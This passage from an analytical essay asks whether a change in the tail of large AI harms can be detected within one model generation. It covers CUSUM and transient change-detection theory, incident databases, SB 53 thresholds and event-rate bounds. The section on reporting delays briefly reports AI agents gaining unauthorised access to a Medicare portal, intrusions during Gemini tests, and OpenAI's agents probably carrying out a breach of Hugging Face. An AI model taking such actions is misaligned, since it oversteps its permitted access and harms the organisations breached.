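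*Time-Varying Tails* (Li and Peng, 2026) makes this last objection to earlier tests and proposes a test that responds only to the exponent. The test estimates the exponent in a moving window and measures how far the estimates stray from a constant. In simulations of a drop in the exponent from 3.3 to 2, it detected the change 56 per cent of the time with 1,000 observations, of which about 100 counted as the tail, and 63 per cent with 2,000 observations and a tail of 150. For an analyst who knew the date and direction of the change, the formula gives 82 and 93 per cent. Much of the gap is probably due to the lack of that information.

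They then applied the test to daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1990 to 2026. With about 200 of the 9,179 trading days in the tail, they found no significant change in the exponent of the raw losses ($p = 0.22$). After adjusting for calm and turbulent periods, they found a significant change ($p = 0.02$), but it was no longer significant when they counted only about 100 days as the tail ($p = 0.42$). Even with 36 years of daily data, the result depended on where the tail begins, though tail changes in markets may well be much subtler than those AI would bring.

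Independence matters here as well. Bad days on the stock market come in clusters, and ten losses in one crash are less informative than ten separate losses. Li and Peng estimate that clustering raised the variance of their estimates by 46 per cent. A similar degree of clustering among large harms would raise the number of events needed to detect a fall to 0.7 from 49 to about 71. Such clustering is plausible for AI, since many copies of one model can share the same fault.

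*Bootstrap-based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula* (2024) reports a rather more favourable result for a test that compares the tails of two series. When their tail parameters were 2.5 and 2, the test detected the difference in only 34 per cent of simulations with 50 tail events, but in 95 per cent with 200. The formula gives about 70 per cent for two independent samples of 200. A difference between two series that run side by side may be easier to detect than one between an earlier and a later period.

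All these tests measure only the exponent $a$, which would stay the same if every event became three times as deadly. Fan, Glynn and Pelger (2018), in *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series*, point out that tests of the tail index miss such changes, and propose testing the *expected shortfall* instead, which is the average size of, say, the worst 5 per cent of observations. However, their theory requires sizes to have a finite variance, and a power law has one only when $a$ is above 2. With an exponent near 1, the expected shortfall may not even exist. A simpler remedy for large harms is to count events above a fixed threshold, because the count would rise if every event became three times as deadly.

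Errors in the data cause problems that recording more events can't fix. Death tolls and damage estimates are often rough, and *Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) finds that even small, unbiased measurement errors change the shape of a power-law sample and bias the estimated exponent. Tang and colleagues prove that if some fraction of the observations can be arbitrarily wrong, changes below a certain size stay undetectable, however long the record. An improvement in recording from one regime to the next could also be mistaken for a tail change.

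### Is one catastrophe enough?

Someone might object that nobody would wait for 13 events, let alone 49, after an AI system had killed 50,000 people. One event can indeed be strong evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong: it is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a single event whose size is $x$ times the threshold, the ratio in favour of the new exponent is

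$$\frac{a_1}{a_0}\,x^{\,a_0 - a_1}.$$

A harm of 50,000 deaths is 1,000 times a threshold of 50, so the likelihood ratio for an exponent of 0.5 against 1 is $0.5 \times 1{,}000^{0.5}$, or about 16 to 1.

How convincing that is depends on how likely halving seemed beforehand. If halving and no change seemed equally likely, the event raises the probability of halving to 94 per cent. If the probability of halving was 10 per cent, it rises to 64 per cent, and if it was 1 per cent, it rises to only 14 per cent.

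The other events are evidence too. An event that barely crosses the threshold has a ratio of 0.5, so it favours the old exponent by two to one, and four such events cancel the evidence from the catastrophe. The median event under the old exponent kills 100 people, and eight events of that size also cancel it. Reporting only the catastrophe therefore exaggerates the case for a change.

Waiting for a catastrophe is also a slow way to detect a change. Even after the exponent has fallen to 0.5, only one event in 32 exceeds 1,000 times the threshold, so 13 events have about a one-in-three chance of including one that large. At a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an analyst who looked only at the largest of 13 events would detect the halving 57 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for an analyst who used all 13 sizes.

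The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how misleading the largest event can be. They killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest terrorist attack on record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack of this size was unlikely given the rest of the record of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the event, drew many artificial records at random from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail to each record, and calculated the chance that the tail would produce at least one attack as large. That chance was between 11 and 35 per cent, depending largely on the model of the tail.

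The likelihood ratio formula applies to an event that nobody selected for its size, but people single out the September 11th attacks because they were the largest of thousands. A long record will usually contain an event that looks very unlikely in isolation. Ignoring this selection would have given a very different result. The fitted power law starts at 10 deaths and has a tail exponent of about 1.4, so an attack that killed nearly 300 times that many people, taken by itself, favours a halved exponent by more than 25 to 1.

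People also tend to choose the alternative exponent after seeing the event, which can inflate the ratio. The exponent that best fits a single event of 1,000 times the threshold is 0.14, and using it raises the ratio from 16 to 53. That exponent is implausibly low, since it would put half of all large-harm events above 120 times the threshold. If the analyst had said in advance only that the exponent could have fallen to any value between 0.5 and 1, all equally likely, the ratio would be less than 6.

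The tail itself is also uncertain. The calculation depends on how often the old regime would have produced an event 1,000 times the threshold, and a record of a few dozen events provides almost no direct evidence of that. The analyst has to extrapolate from smaller events using a formula that may be wrong. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly like a power law on the usual graph. Clauset and Woodard could not clearly separate the power law from two rival models even with their much longer record. The threshold where the tail begins is hard to locate too. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 tail events to locate it well.

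The catastrophe might also be explained by an old tail that was heavier than estimated. If the exponent had been 0.7 all along, the event favours a new exponent of 0.5 by less than 3 to 1. A small baseline can't rule this out. If 20 earlier events give an estimate of exactly 1, for example, they favour 1 over 0.7 by only about 3 to 1. A catastrophe can therefore be good evidence that the danger is greater than people believed but poor evidence that it has recently grown. For an immediate decision about whether to restrict a system, it may matter only that the danger is greater than believed. To find out whether the latest generation is to blame, investigators would learn more from how the catastrophe happened than from the number of dead.

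## Detecting a change that ends before the alarm

The sample sizes above assume a finished batch of events and a known start date for the regime. People who monitor harms as they happen do not know whether or when a change occurred. After each event they must either announce a change or wait for more evidence, and a short regime may end while they wait. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*.

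### The CUSUM rule

The standard solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each event receives a score, which is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio (the same ratio that measured the evidence from a single catastrophe). The analyst adds up the scores as events arrive, restarts at zero whenever the sum turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. In the notation of *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), slightly simplified, the sum after event $t$ is

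$$\Lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \Lambda_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the old and new densities of event sizes. Without the restart, a long uneventful period would build up a large negative balance, and a later change would have to cancel it before the sum could rise above zero.

For a fall in the tail exponent from 1 to 0.5, an event with log size $y = \ln(x/x_0)$ scores

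$$-0.693 + 0.5\,y.$$

With a threshold of 50 deaths, an event that kills 200 people scores zero, and a smaller event has a negative score, which counts against a change. In the earlier example of five events that kill 60, 75, 100, 150 and 1,000 people, the first four have negative scores, so the sum stays at zero until the fifth raises it to 0.80.

While the exponent is still 1, the average score is $-0.193$ and the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average score is $+0.307$ and the sum tends to climb. The average after the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much information an event provides on average in favour of the new distribution when that distribution is true.

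The threshold depends on how many false alarms the analyst will tolerate. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest acceptable average number of events between false alarms. As *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) explains, a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is enough to guarantee it. The average delay after a permanent change is then roughly

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\text{information per event}}.$$

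With $\gamma = 100$ the threshold is 4.6, and the delay is $4.6/0.307$, or about 15 events.

No rule detects permanent changes better than CUSUM by the usual standard. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. In 1971 Lorden suggested judging such rules by their average delay in the worst case, when the date of the change and the events before it are least favourable. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes his proof that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal.

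Suppose the regime produces only five events. Their scores add up to 1.5 on average, about a third of the 4.6 needed for an alarm. Ignoring restarts, the chance that the five scores add up to at least 4.6 is about 10 per cent. An exact calculation, which also counts alarms before the fifth event, gives a 12 per cent chance of an alarm.

The threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is stricter than necessary. In this example it produces a false alarm only once in about 1,270 events, because the sum usually jumps well past the threshold when it crosses. An analyst who will accept one false alarm per 100 events can lower the threshold to 2.2. The average delay then falls to about eight events and the chance of an alarm within five events rises to 43 per cent, but the regime would still usually end undetected.

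Improvements are slower to detect. If the exponent doubles from 1 to 2, an event scores $0.693 - y$, which can never exceed 0.693 however small the event is. At the threshold of 4.6, an alarm requires at least seven events and on average about 24, so a regime with five events could never trigger one. Scores for a deterioration have no upper limit, so a single event can trigger the alarm, though at this threshold it would have to kill two million people.

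### Average delay and the chance of detection

An average delay of eight events is of little use if the regime produces only five, because the average includes alarms on the tenth or twentieth event after the change, which would never happen.

It can also favour the wrong rule. A much simpler rule, known as the Shewhart test, ignores all past events and raises an alarm whenever the latest one is extreme enough. For one false alarm per 100 events when the exponent is 1, the limit is 5,000 deaths. After the exponent falls to 0.5, one event in ten exceeds that limit, so the average delay is ten events. By average delay, CUSUM is clearly better. The table compares the chances of an alarm by the time a given number of events have followed the change, if the CUSUM sum starts at zero:

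| Events after the change | CUSUM, threshold 4.6 | CUSUM, threshold 2.2 | Any event above 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 14% | 19% |
| 3 | 4% | 24% | 27% |
| 4 | 8% | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 12% | 43% | 41% |
| Average delay | 16 events | 8 events | 10 events |
| Events between false alarms | 1,270 | 100 | 100 |

In a regime with three events, the simple rule is more likely than CUSUM to detect the change, even though its average delay is longer. CUSUM's advantage comes from accumulating evidence, and a very short regime ends before it can accumulate much.

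For this reason, research on *transient* changes, which last a limited time, usually measures the probability of detection within a time window. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2023) distinguishes three situations. Some changes, such as water contamination, can still be detected after they end, and average delay may still be a sensible measure for them. Others, such as attacks, must be detected by a deadline, and a later alarm counts as a miss. A third kind lasts a long time but needs to be detected quickly. A change in the tail of AI harms is most like an attack if the purpose of detecting it is to restrict the systems responsible while people still use them.

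They also criticise the usual measure of false alarms, which is the average number of events before one occurs. A rule could ignore the data, wait 100 events and then raise an alarm almost immediately. Its average would exceed 100 events, but the rule would be useless. They prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length, provided that none has occurred before it. The choice of measure makes little practical difference for CUSUM, because its false alarms occur at a nearly constant rate.

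### The best possible rules

Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, looked for the rule most likely to detect the change within the window, again in the worst case and with a limit on false alarms. They found the problem very difficult for any fixed window longer than one observation. They solved it for a window whose length is random and follows a geometric distribution, meaning that the change is equally likely to end after each observation, however long it has lasted.

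The optimal rule is then a modified CUSUM that multiplies each likelihood ratio by the probability that the change continues. If a change lasts five events on average, that probability is 0.8, which subtracts 0.22 from every score. In the example of the halved exponent, the average score after the change would fall from 0.307 to 0.084. The optimal threshold also falls, so the rule isn't as weak as the lower average implies.

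In their simulations, the modified rule beat ordinary CUSUM by about one percentage point at most. The length of the change mattered much more. With a strong signal, the modified rule detected 37 per cent of changes that lasted five observations on average, 61 per cent of those that lasted ten and 78 per cent of those that lasted twenty. With a weaker signal, it detected 15, 35 and 56 per cent respectively. The limit on false alarms was strict, at one chance in 1,000 per 20 observations, but even the weaker signal provided 0.72 units of information per observation, more than twice as much as a halved tail exponent does.

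In further simulations, every change lasted exactly five observations. Detection of the strong signal rose from 37 to 67 per cent, but detection of the weak one fell from 15 to 9. This is probably because many random durations are too short to reveal even a strong signal, while a few are long enough to reveal a weak one. If AI regimes also vary in length and their tail changes are subtle, the changes people detect will come disproportionately from the longest regimes.

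The fixed window has since become more tractable. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, count an alarm as a success if it comes within the first $\xi$ observations after a change, and give no credit for a later one. Their rule looks only at the last $\xi$ observations. For every date in that window on which the change could have begun, it multiplies the likelihood ratios from that date to the present, and then it adds up the products. With a window of two, and with $\ell_t$ as the likelihood ratio of observation $t$, the statistic is

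$$\ell_t + \ell_{t-1}\,\ell_t.$$

The rule raises an alarm when this statistic crosses a boundary that depends on the recent evidence. The boundary moves because strong evidence today is still useful tomorrow, when it could combine with the next observation.

They prove that this rule has the highest possible average chance of success, giving more weight to dates that the monitor is likely to reach without a false alarm. For windows of two or more, they don't claim that it is the best rule in the worst case. For a window of one, past observations don't help, and the rule reduces to the Shewhart test, which is also optimal in the worst case. It follows that if the exponent halves and an analyst accepts one false alarm per 100 events on average, no method can guarantee more than a 10 per cent chance of detecting the change from the first event after it.

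They also prove that if the window contains more observations than $\ln\gamma$ divided by the information per observation, a simpler version with a fixed boundary detects the change with a probability that approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. In the example, this window length is again about 15 events. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee detection with 16 events. It also doesn't prove that shorter windows must fail, but in their simulations with shorter windows, the probability that the evidence reached the alarm level fell as the limit on false alarms became stricter.

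In their comparisons, a better rule can add little when observations are scarce. For a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data, with a window of two and about 100 observations between false alarms, the optimal rule detected 19 per cent of changes at the least favourable starting date they tested. The Shewhart test detected 18 per cent and CUSUM 10 per cent. Another simulation used exponentially distributed data, with a rate that rose from 1 to 8 and a window of three. The logarithms of power-law sizes are also exponentially distributed, so for large harms this would correspond to a tail exponent that rises from 1 to 8, an improvement so large that hardly any event would then reach even twice the threshold. With about 100 observations between false alarms, the optimal rule still missed about a quarter of these changes.

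### When the new exponent is unknown

All these rules require specifying the new distribution in advance, and a wrong guess can delay detection. The CUSUM above is tuned to a fall in the exponent from 1 to 0.5. If the exponent falls only to 0.8, the average score is $-0.07$, so the sum still tends to drift down and a permanent change could go unnoticed for a long time. The average score is positive only when the exponent is below about 0.72.

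One remedy is a moving average of the last few observations, which does not require guessing the size of the change. Tartakovsky and colleagues tested one against a modified CUSUM tuned to a signal twice as strong as the real one. The moving average detected 25 per cent of changes, compared with 17 per cent for the CUSUM. For large harms, the method would average the log sizes of the last few events, which amounts to estimating the tail exponent from those events alone.

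The analyst must still choose how many events to average. In *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream*, Wu and Siegmund (2022) found that a moving average's performance depends heavily on this choice and is best when the window matches the length of the signal. They recommend an exponentially weighted average, in which older observations gradually lose weight, because its design doesn't depend on the signal's length. But their version gives each new observation a weight of only 5 per cent, and they tested it on signals of at least 20 observations. With five large harms, any average would consist mostly of noise or of events from before the change.

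### No return to normal, and no more events

The theory of transient changes was developed for signals such as a satellite's streak across a telescope image. The background is the same before and after the streak, and a monitor can measure it for as long as necessary. Tartakovsky and colleagues, Sokolov and colleagues, and Tajer and Heydari all assume that observations return to this known normal state when the change ends.

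An AI generation usually gives way to another whose tail is also unknown. The analyst may never get a long record of the normal state, and may have only a few events from the previous regime as a baseline. Tajer and Heydari warn that their exact guarantees generally fail when the distributions are estimated, and leave unknown distributions to future work. They also mention research on processes that pass through several intermediate states. This seems closer to a series of AI generations, but those processes eventually settle permanently into a new state.

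Evidence from one regime can also distort the test for the next. Suppose a regime with an exponent of 0.5 ends after five events and leaves the CUSUM at 1.5. If the exponent in the next regime is 1, the CUSUM takes about eight events on average to return to zero. A large event before then could trigger an alarm due mostly to the earlier generation, and people might restrict the wrong systems. The analyst could restart the CUSUM with each new regime, but would have to know when each one begins.

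In the model that Tajer and Heydari use, every change leads to the same known distribution, so a monitor that misses one change may still catch a later one. A monitor of AI harms gets no such second chance with a new generation unless the tail of that generation's harm distribution has changed in the same way, in which case the new generation arguably belongs to the same regime.

Instead of trying to raise an alarm in time, an analyst could examine each regime after it has ended. The analyst could then use all the events at once and, if the regime's dates are clear from other evidence, wouldn't have to search for the date of the change. With five events, a known baseline and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a retrospective test would detect a halved exponent 52 per cent of the time. If the baseline consists of only 20 earlier events, the chance drops to a little over 40 per cent.

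Waiting won't raise these figures, because an ended regime produces no more events. Its record can grow only if people discover harms that had already occurred. With five events, the exponent would have to fall from 1 to about a third for a retrospective test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A smaller change that left only five events may never be proven unless the analyst can use evidence from other generations.

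## How often AI causes large harms, and how late they become known

The regime with five large harms was an invented example. Nobody publishes the event rate $\lambda$, so an analyst has to estimate it from collections of news reports about AI. These collections contain thousands of entries, but most describe harms far below 50 deaths or one billion dollars, and the number of entries depends heavily on how people collect the reports.

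### Where the counts come from

The AI Incident Database is a public list of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors review the submissions and merge reports about the same event into one numbered incident. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1,828.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grade these incidents in their AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A large language model reads the reports and sorts each incident by risk, cause and harm. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, with ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had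 a rating of 5. The ratings rank harms without measuring the amount lost, so a 5 doesn't necessarily mean a loss of a billion dollars. All the tracker's incidents come from the database, so the tracker is not an independent check on it.

The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is about ten times as large because software collects its entries from the news. An AI model writes the summaries and labels. The monitor listed about 18,100 entries in early October 2026, but its total is unstable. In mid-September the OECD page showed about 17,629 entries, while a version of the page with a newer event at the top showed about 17,048.

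### Why the totals are not a harm rate

The collections differ in what they count. The OECD total includes *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. In September 2026 these included a warning by the UN's human rights chief and another by Anthropic's chief executive. The same call for slower AI development appears twice on one day, under two headlines. A North Korean missile test counts as an incident, although the entry mentions no casualties.

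In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that even a count of real harms would depend on how much people use AI, how much harm each use causes, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. The count could therefore rise without AI becoming more dangerous. For example, if use doubled and the chance of a report rose by half, the count would triple.

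The chance that an AI harm is reported has probably risen. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of AI incidents grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise, and that news covers only a fraction of the harms people experience. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both trends can be real, but neither measures harm per use.

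Editors also add old events, and their research can account for part of a rise in new entries. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from August to October 2025, and his next roundup (2026) covers 108 added in the following three months. From August to mid-November 2026 the database added 210, a pace about 80 per cent faster than a year earlier. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148 new entries, and about one in ten concerns Kosovo because he had decided to search the local press and work backwards. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, and an earlier batch includes manipulated videos from Croatia that date from 2023 and 2024. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harms occur.

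Entries also vary in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The two matching entries for 2024 described two cases, while the 12 for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the 2025 cases presumably come from three entries that combine many cases, and one of those entries is based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

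Severity grades could solve the problem of unequal entries, but the existing grades are too unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts, working separately, and eight language models graded the same ten incidents. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two experts' agreement on severity was 0.31. Several models agreed at least that well with the experts' final joint verdict, but 0.31 is weak agreement. One model, Haiku 4.5, gave the same answer on repeated runs only 69 per cent of the time on average. The team plans to regrade the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. That should improve the grades, but the old and new ones won't be comparable.

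### Why 96 per cent of driverless-car incidents look minor

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct some of these biases with methods from disease surveillance. They studied 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database, and the 565 news reports linked to them, from July 2014 to February 2025. They adjusted the counts for late reports and, where they had the figures, for miles driven. Then they used several algorithms to look for shifts between phases, such as rapid growth or a stable background level.

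California is a good place to test this approach because companies testing driverless cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days. The monthly counts in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the mandatory reports, and the phases matched only slightly more often than they would by chance. When Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the burst of news coverage looked like a rise in risk. The researchers concluded that the statistical model was not enough by itself and that experts must interpret its results.

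Abraham and colleagues' severity grades were meant to record effects on national security, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that an incident did little harm. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were "negligible", 39 were "minor", three were "substantial" and none was "severe", so 96 per cent fell into the two lowest grades. They acknowledge that even the fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 are not graded "severe". Of the three substantial incidents, one concerns a navigation app during a wildfire and another concerns claims that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Only the third, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, involved a driverless car injuring someone.

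The 96 per cent figure is therefore almost no evidence about the tail of the harm distribution. The four grades don't rank deaths above allegations, so an analyst can't fit an exponent to them. Cars are also a poor source of data on large harms, since a single crash seldom kills more than a few people.

### Which events pass a high threshold

The threshold of 50 deaths or one billion dollars is close to one in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act covers *frontier models*, which are the most computationally demanding general-purpose models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,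 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition is looser than a threshold of 50 deaths because it also counts serious injuries, but it is much narrower in other respects. A faulty medical model that killed 1,000 patients over several years might not qualify, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and the model might not have done any of the three things.

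No publicly known event clearly meets the definition. Mengesha and colleagues note that SB 53 does not require developers to make their reports public, so the state could know of an event that outsiders don't. Fifty deaths would be hard to keep secret, but AI's role in them could stay hidden.

The count may no longer be zero under a broader definition of AI. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 contains two candidates. One is an American strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. Atherton describes the strike as deadly but gives no death toll. Even if more than 50 people died, investigators would have to find out whether the system chose the target and whether officers would have chosen the same one without it. SB 53 would probably not settle the matter, because it excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

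The other candidate is Google's earthquake warning system for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. More than 50,000 people died, but only the deaths that a proper warning would have prevented count towards the threshold. If a warning would have saved one in a thousand of those who died, the failure passes the threshold. Nobody can observe that number directly, and it is debatable whether software that detects shaking through phones' motion sensors is AI.

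Including older automation raises the count further. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. In both cases, flight-control software acted on false readings from a sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Few people would now call this software AI, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the MIT export covers "AI, algorithmic, or automated systems". Its third incident, dated 2018, lists airline passengers and crew as the people harmed and is almost certainly the 737 MAX. It is rated 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm, so even a crash that kills everyone on board may not receive the top rating.

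An analyst must also decide whether to count the two crashes as one event or two. They happened on different days and different continents, but they involved the same faulty software, so they are not independent.

Financial harms are harder to count. Taiwanese prosecutors say a romance scam that used voice-cloning software took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. Another entry links $75 million to scam networks that used a supposedly AI-powered platform. Both sums are far below a billion dollars and accumulated over many separate frauds. Ten incidents have the top grade for direct financial harm. If all ten had been billion-dollar losses since the start of 2023, there would have been about three a year, which is a rough upper limit. Most were probably much smaller, but the grades are too unreliable to rule out a few larger losses elsewhere in the database.

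Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to five would provide more data, but it could also change the estimated tail exponent even when the danger of catastrophe has not changed. Events with at least five deaths would be ten times as common as events with at least 50 if the exponent is 1, and about three times as common if it is 0.5. Both figures assume that smaller events follow the same power law, which they may not. The larger sample would start to include serious road crashes, for example, which can hardly ever grow into disasters with thousands of victims. Small incidents may still be useful as warnings.

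Combining deaths and dollars raises a similar problem. The two thresholds equate one death with 20 million dollars. Another exchange rate would rank the same events differently and could give a different exponent.

### What a count of zero can show

If large harms occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If events occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years falls to 5 per cent when $\lambda T$ is about 3. So after $T$ years without an event, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below $3/T$ a year, a result known as the *rule of three*.

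The period from the start of 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, to mid-November 2026 is 3.9 years. If no large harms occurred in that time, the upper bound on their rate is about 0.8 a year. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if there was one event, 6.3 if there were two and 9.2 if there were four. The table applies these bounds to deaths only.

| What counts as AI | Events with at least 50 deaths | Period | Average per year | 95% upper bound per year |
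|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models under SB 53 | 0 publicly known | 3.9 years from January 2023 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The school strike and earthquake warnings as well, if they qualify | 0 to 2 | 3.9 years from January 2023 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| The two 737 MAX crashes as well | 2 to 4 | 8.9 years from January 2018 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

The last row starts in 2018 because the first crash happened that year, which makes the average too high. A fairer estimate would start earlier and include other accidents with automated systems, but it would then describe automation in general, which could have a quite different rate from modern AI.

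An upper bound also doesn't estimate the actual rate of large harms. If they occur once a decade, there is a 68 per cent chance of none in 3.9 years, so we can't use a 3.9-year record with none to distinguish that rate from one a century.

The upper bound on the rate is also weaker for a single AI generation. If a one-year generation passes without any large harm, we can conclude only that the rate was probably below three a year. For the seven-week median lead, the bound is about 22 a year. An analyst can tighten the bound by pooling several generations, but must then assume they all had the same rate.

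That assumption is doubtful, because people use AI far more than they did in 2023. If the rate had doubled every year, zero events since the start of 2023 would put the upper bound on the current rate at about 2.2 a year instead of 0.8. If people also learned of AI's role in only half of all large harms, the bound would double to about 4.5 a year.

### How late harms become known

Cases from 2026 give an idea of the delay, although none was a large-harm event. On 18 June, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Intrusions during tests of Google's Gemini took place in May and were confirmed about four months later, in September.

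The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public much sooner. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three to five days later, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. An analyst counting harms from AI has to know both that a breach happened and that AI probably caused it, and here the probable cause became known four days after the breach did.

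People notice at once when 50 people die in one place, but they may not learn for months or years that AI contributed. The failed earthquake warnings entered the AI Incident Database more than three years after the earthquake. Harm spread over many victims can go unnoticed for even longer. The Taiwanese romance scam began in 2022, prosecutors announced charges in September 2026, and the case appeared in the database in November.

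Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between driverless-car incidents and the reports on them, but the curve they fitted to the delays implies that half were shorter than about 17 days. A minority of very late reports raises the average, and some of these may be follow-up articles about well-known accidents. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices, the median delay since 2021 was one day. Intrusions may take longer to discover, because an intruder tries not to be noticed, while a deepfake usually causes harm by being seen or heard.

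All these figures probably understate the true delays, since nobody can measure the delay for a harm that is still unknown. A breach from June 2026 that takes two years to discover can't yet appear in any sample.

A three-month delay is almost twice the seven-week median lead and a quarter of a one-year generation. Harms from the last three months of such a generation would typically become known after it ends. But the delay is small compared with the time between large harms. If large harms occur once every two years, it would take about 26 years to observe even 13 of them, and a three-month delay would add little to that.

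### A range for the event rate

A defensible range for $\lambda$ is 0.1 to 5 large-harm events a year. The lower end is a judgement, since the record is compatible with even lower rates. The upper end is high enough to cover yearly doubling if either both disputed events count or half of all large harms go unrecognised. It also leaves room for financial losses that can't be identified from the grades.

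A reasonable working rate is 0.5 a year. This is the average since 2023 if the school strike and the failed earthquake warnings both count, so it is more likely to be too high than too low for the past. It could be too low for the coming years if use and capabilities keep growing and safeguards don't keep up.

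## The argument that AI generations end before detection

At half a large harm a year, a five-year regime produces 2.5 large-harm events on average, while detecting even a halved tail exponent takes about 13. The argument that AI generations end too soon has five premises:

1. Only large-harm events can establish a tail change.
2. Establishing it takes $n$ of them.
3. They arrive at rate $\lambda$.
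4. The regime that produces them lasts only $L$.
5. Events from other regimes can't make up the shortfall.

If all five are true and $\lambda L$ is well below $n$, the change will probably go undetected. People may still strongly suspect a change, because the conclusion is only about proof at the usual error rates.

The first premise is open to doubt because tests of AI systems may reveal a danger before large harms do. The fifth is also open to doubt, since successive generations may have similar tails. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on how $\lambda L$ compares with $n$, and either $\lambda$ or $L$ can change.

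The least controversial premise is that detecting a change requires many events, and analysts in other fields face the same requirement. *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026) fits a tail exponent to 40 waves of stress in the government bond market and warns that this is too few for a stable estimate. At a rate of one large harm every two years, collecting 40 events would take 80 years.

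### A race between harms and replacement

Comparing $\lambda L$ with $n$ relies on averages, but a regime can last unusually long or produce an unusual number of harms. Suppose large harms arrive independently at a constant rate, and the regime's chance of ending at any moment doesn't depend on its age. Its lifetime then follows an exponential distribution with mean $L$.

A probability lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare shows how to avoid a messy integral in problems of this kind. We can treat the end of the regime as the first arrival in a second random stream, with rate $1/L$, and merge the two streams. The next arrival in the merged stream is a harm, and not the end of the regime, with probability

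$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 1/L} = \frac{\lambda L}{1+\lambda L}.$$

Neither stream has any memory, so the same probability applies again after each harm. For $n$ harms to occur before the regime ends, the next arrival must be a harm $n$ times in a row:

$$P(n \text{ harms before the end}) = \left(\frac{\lambda L}{1+\lambda L}\right)^n.$$

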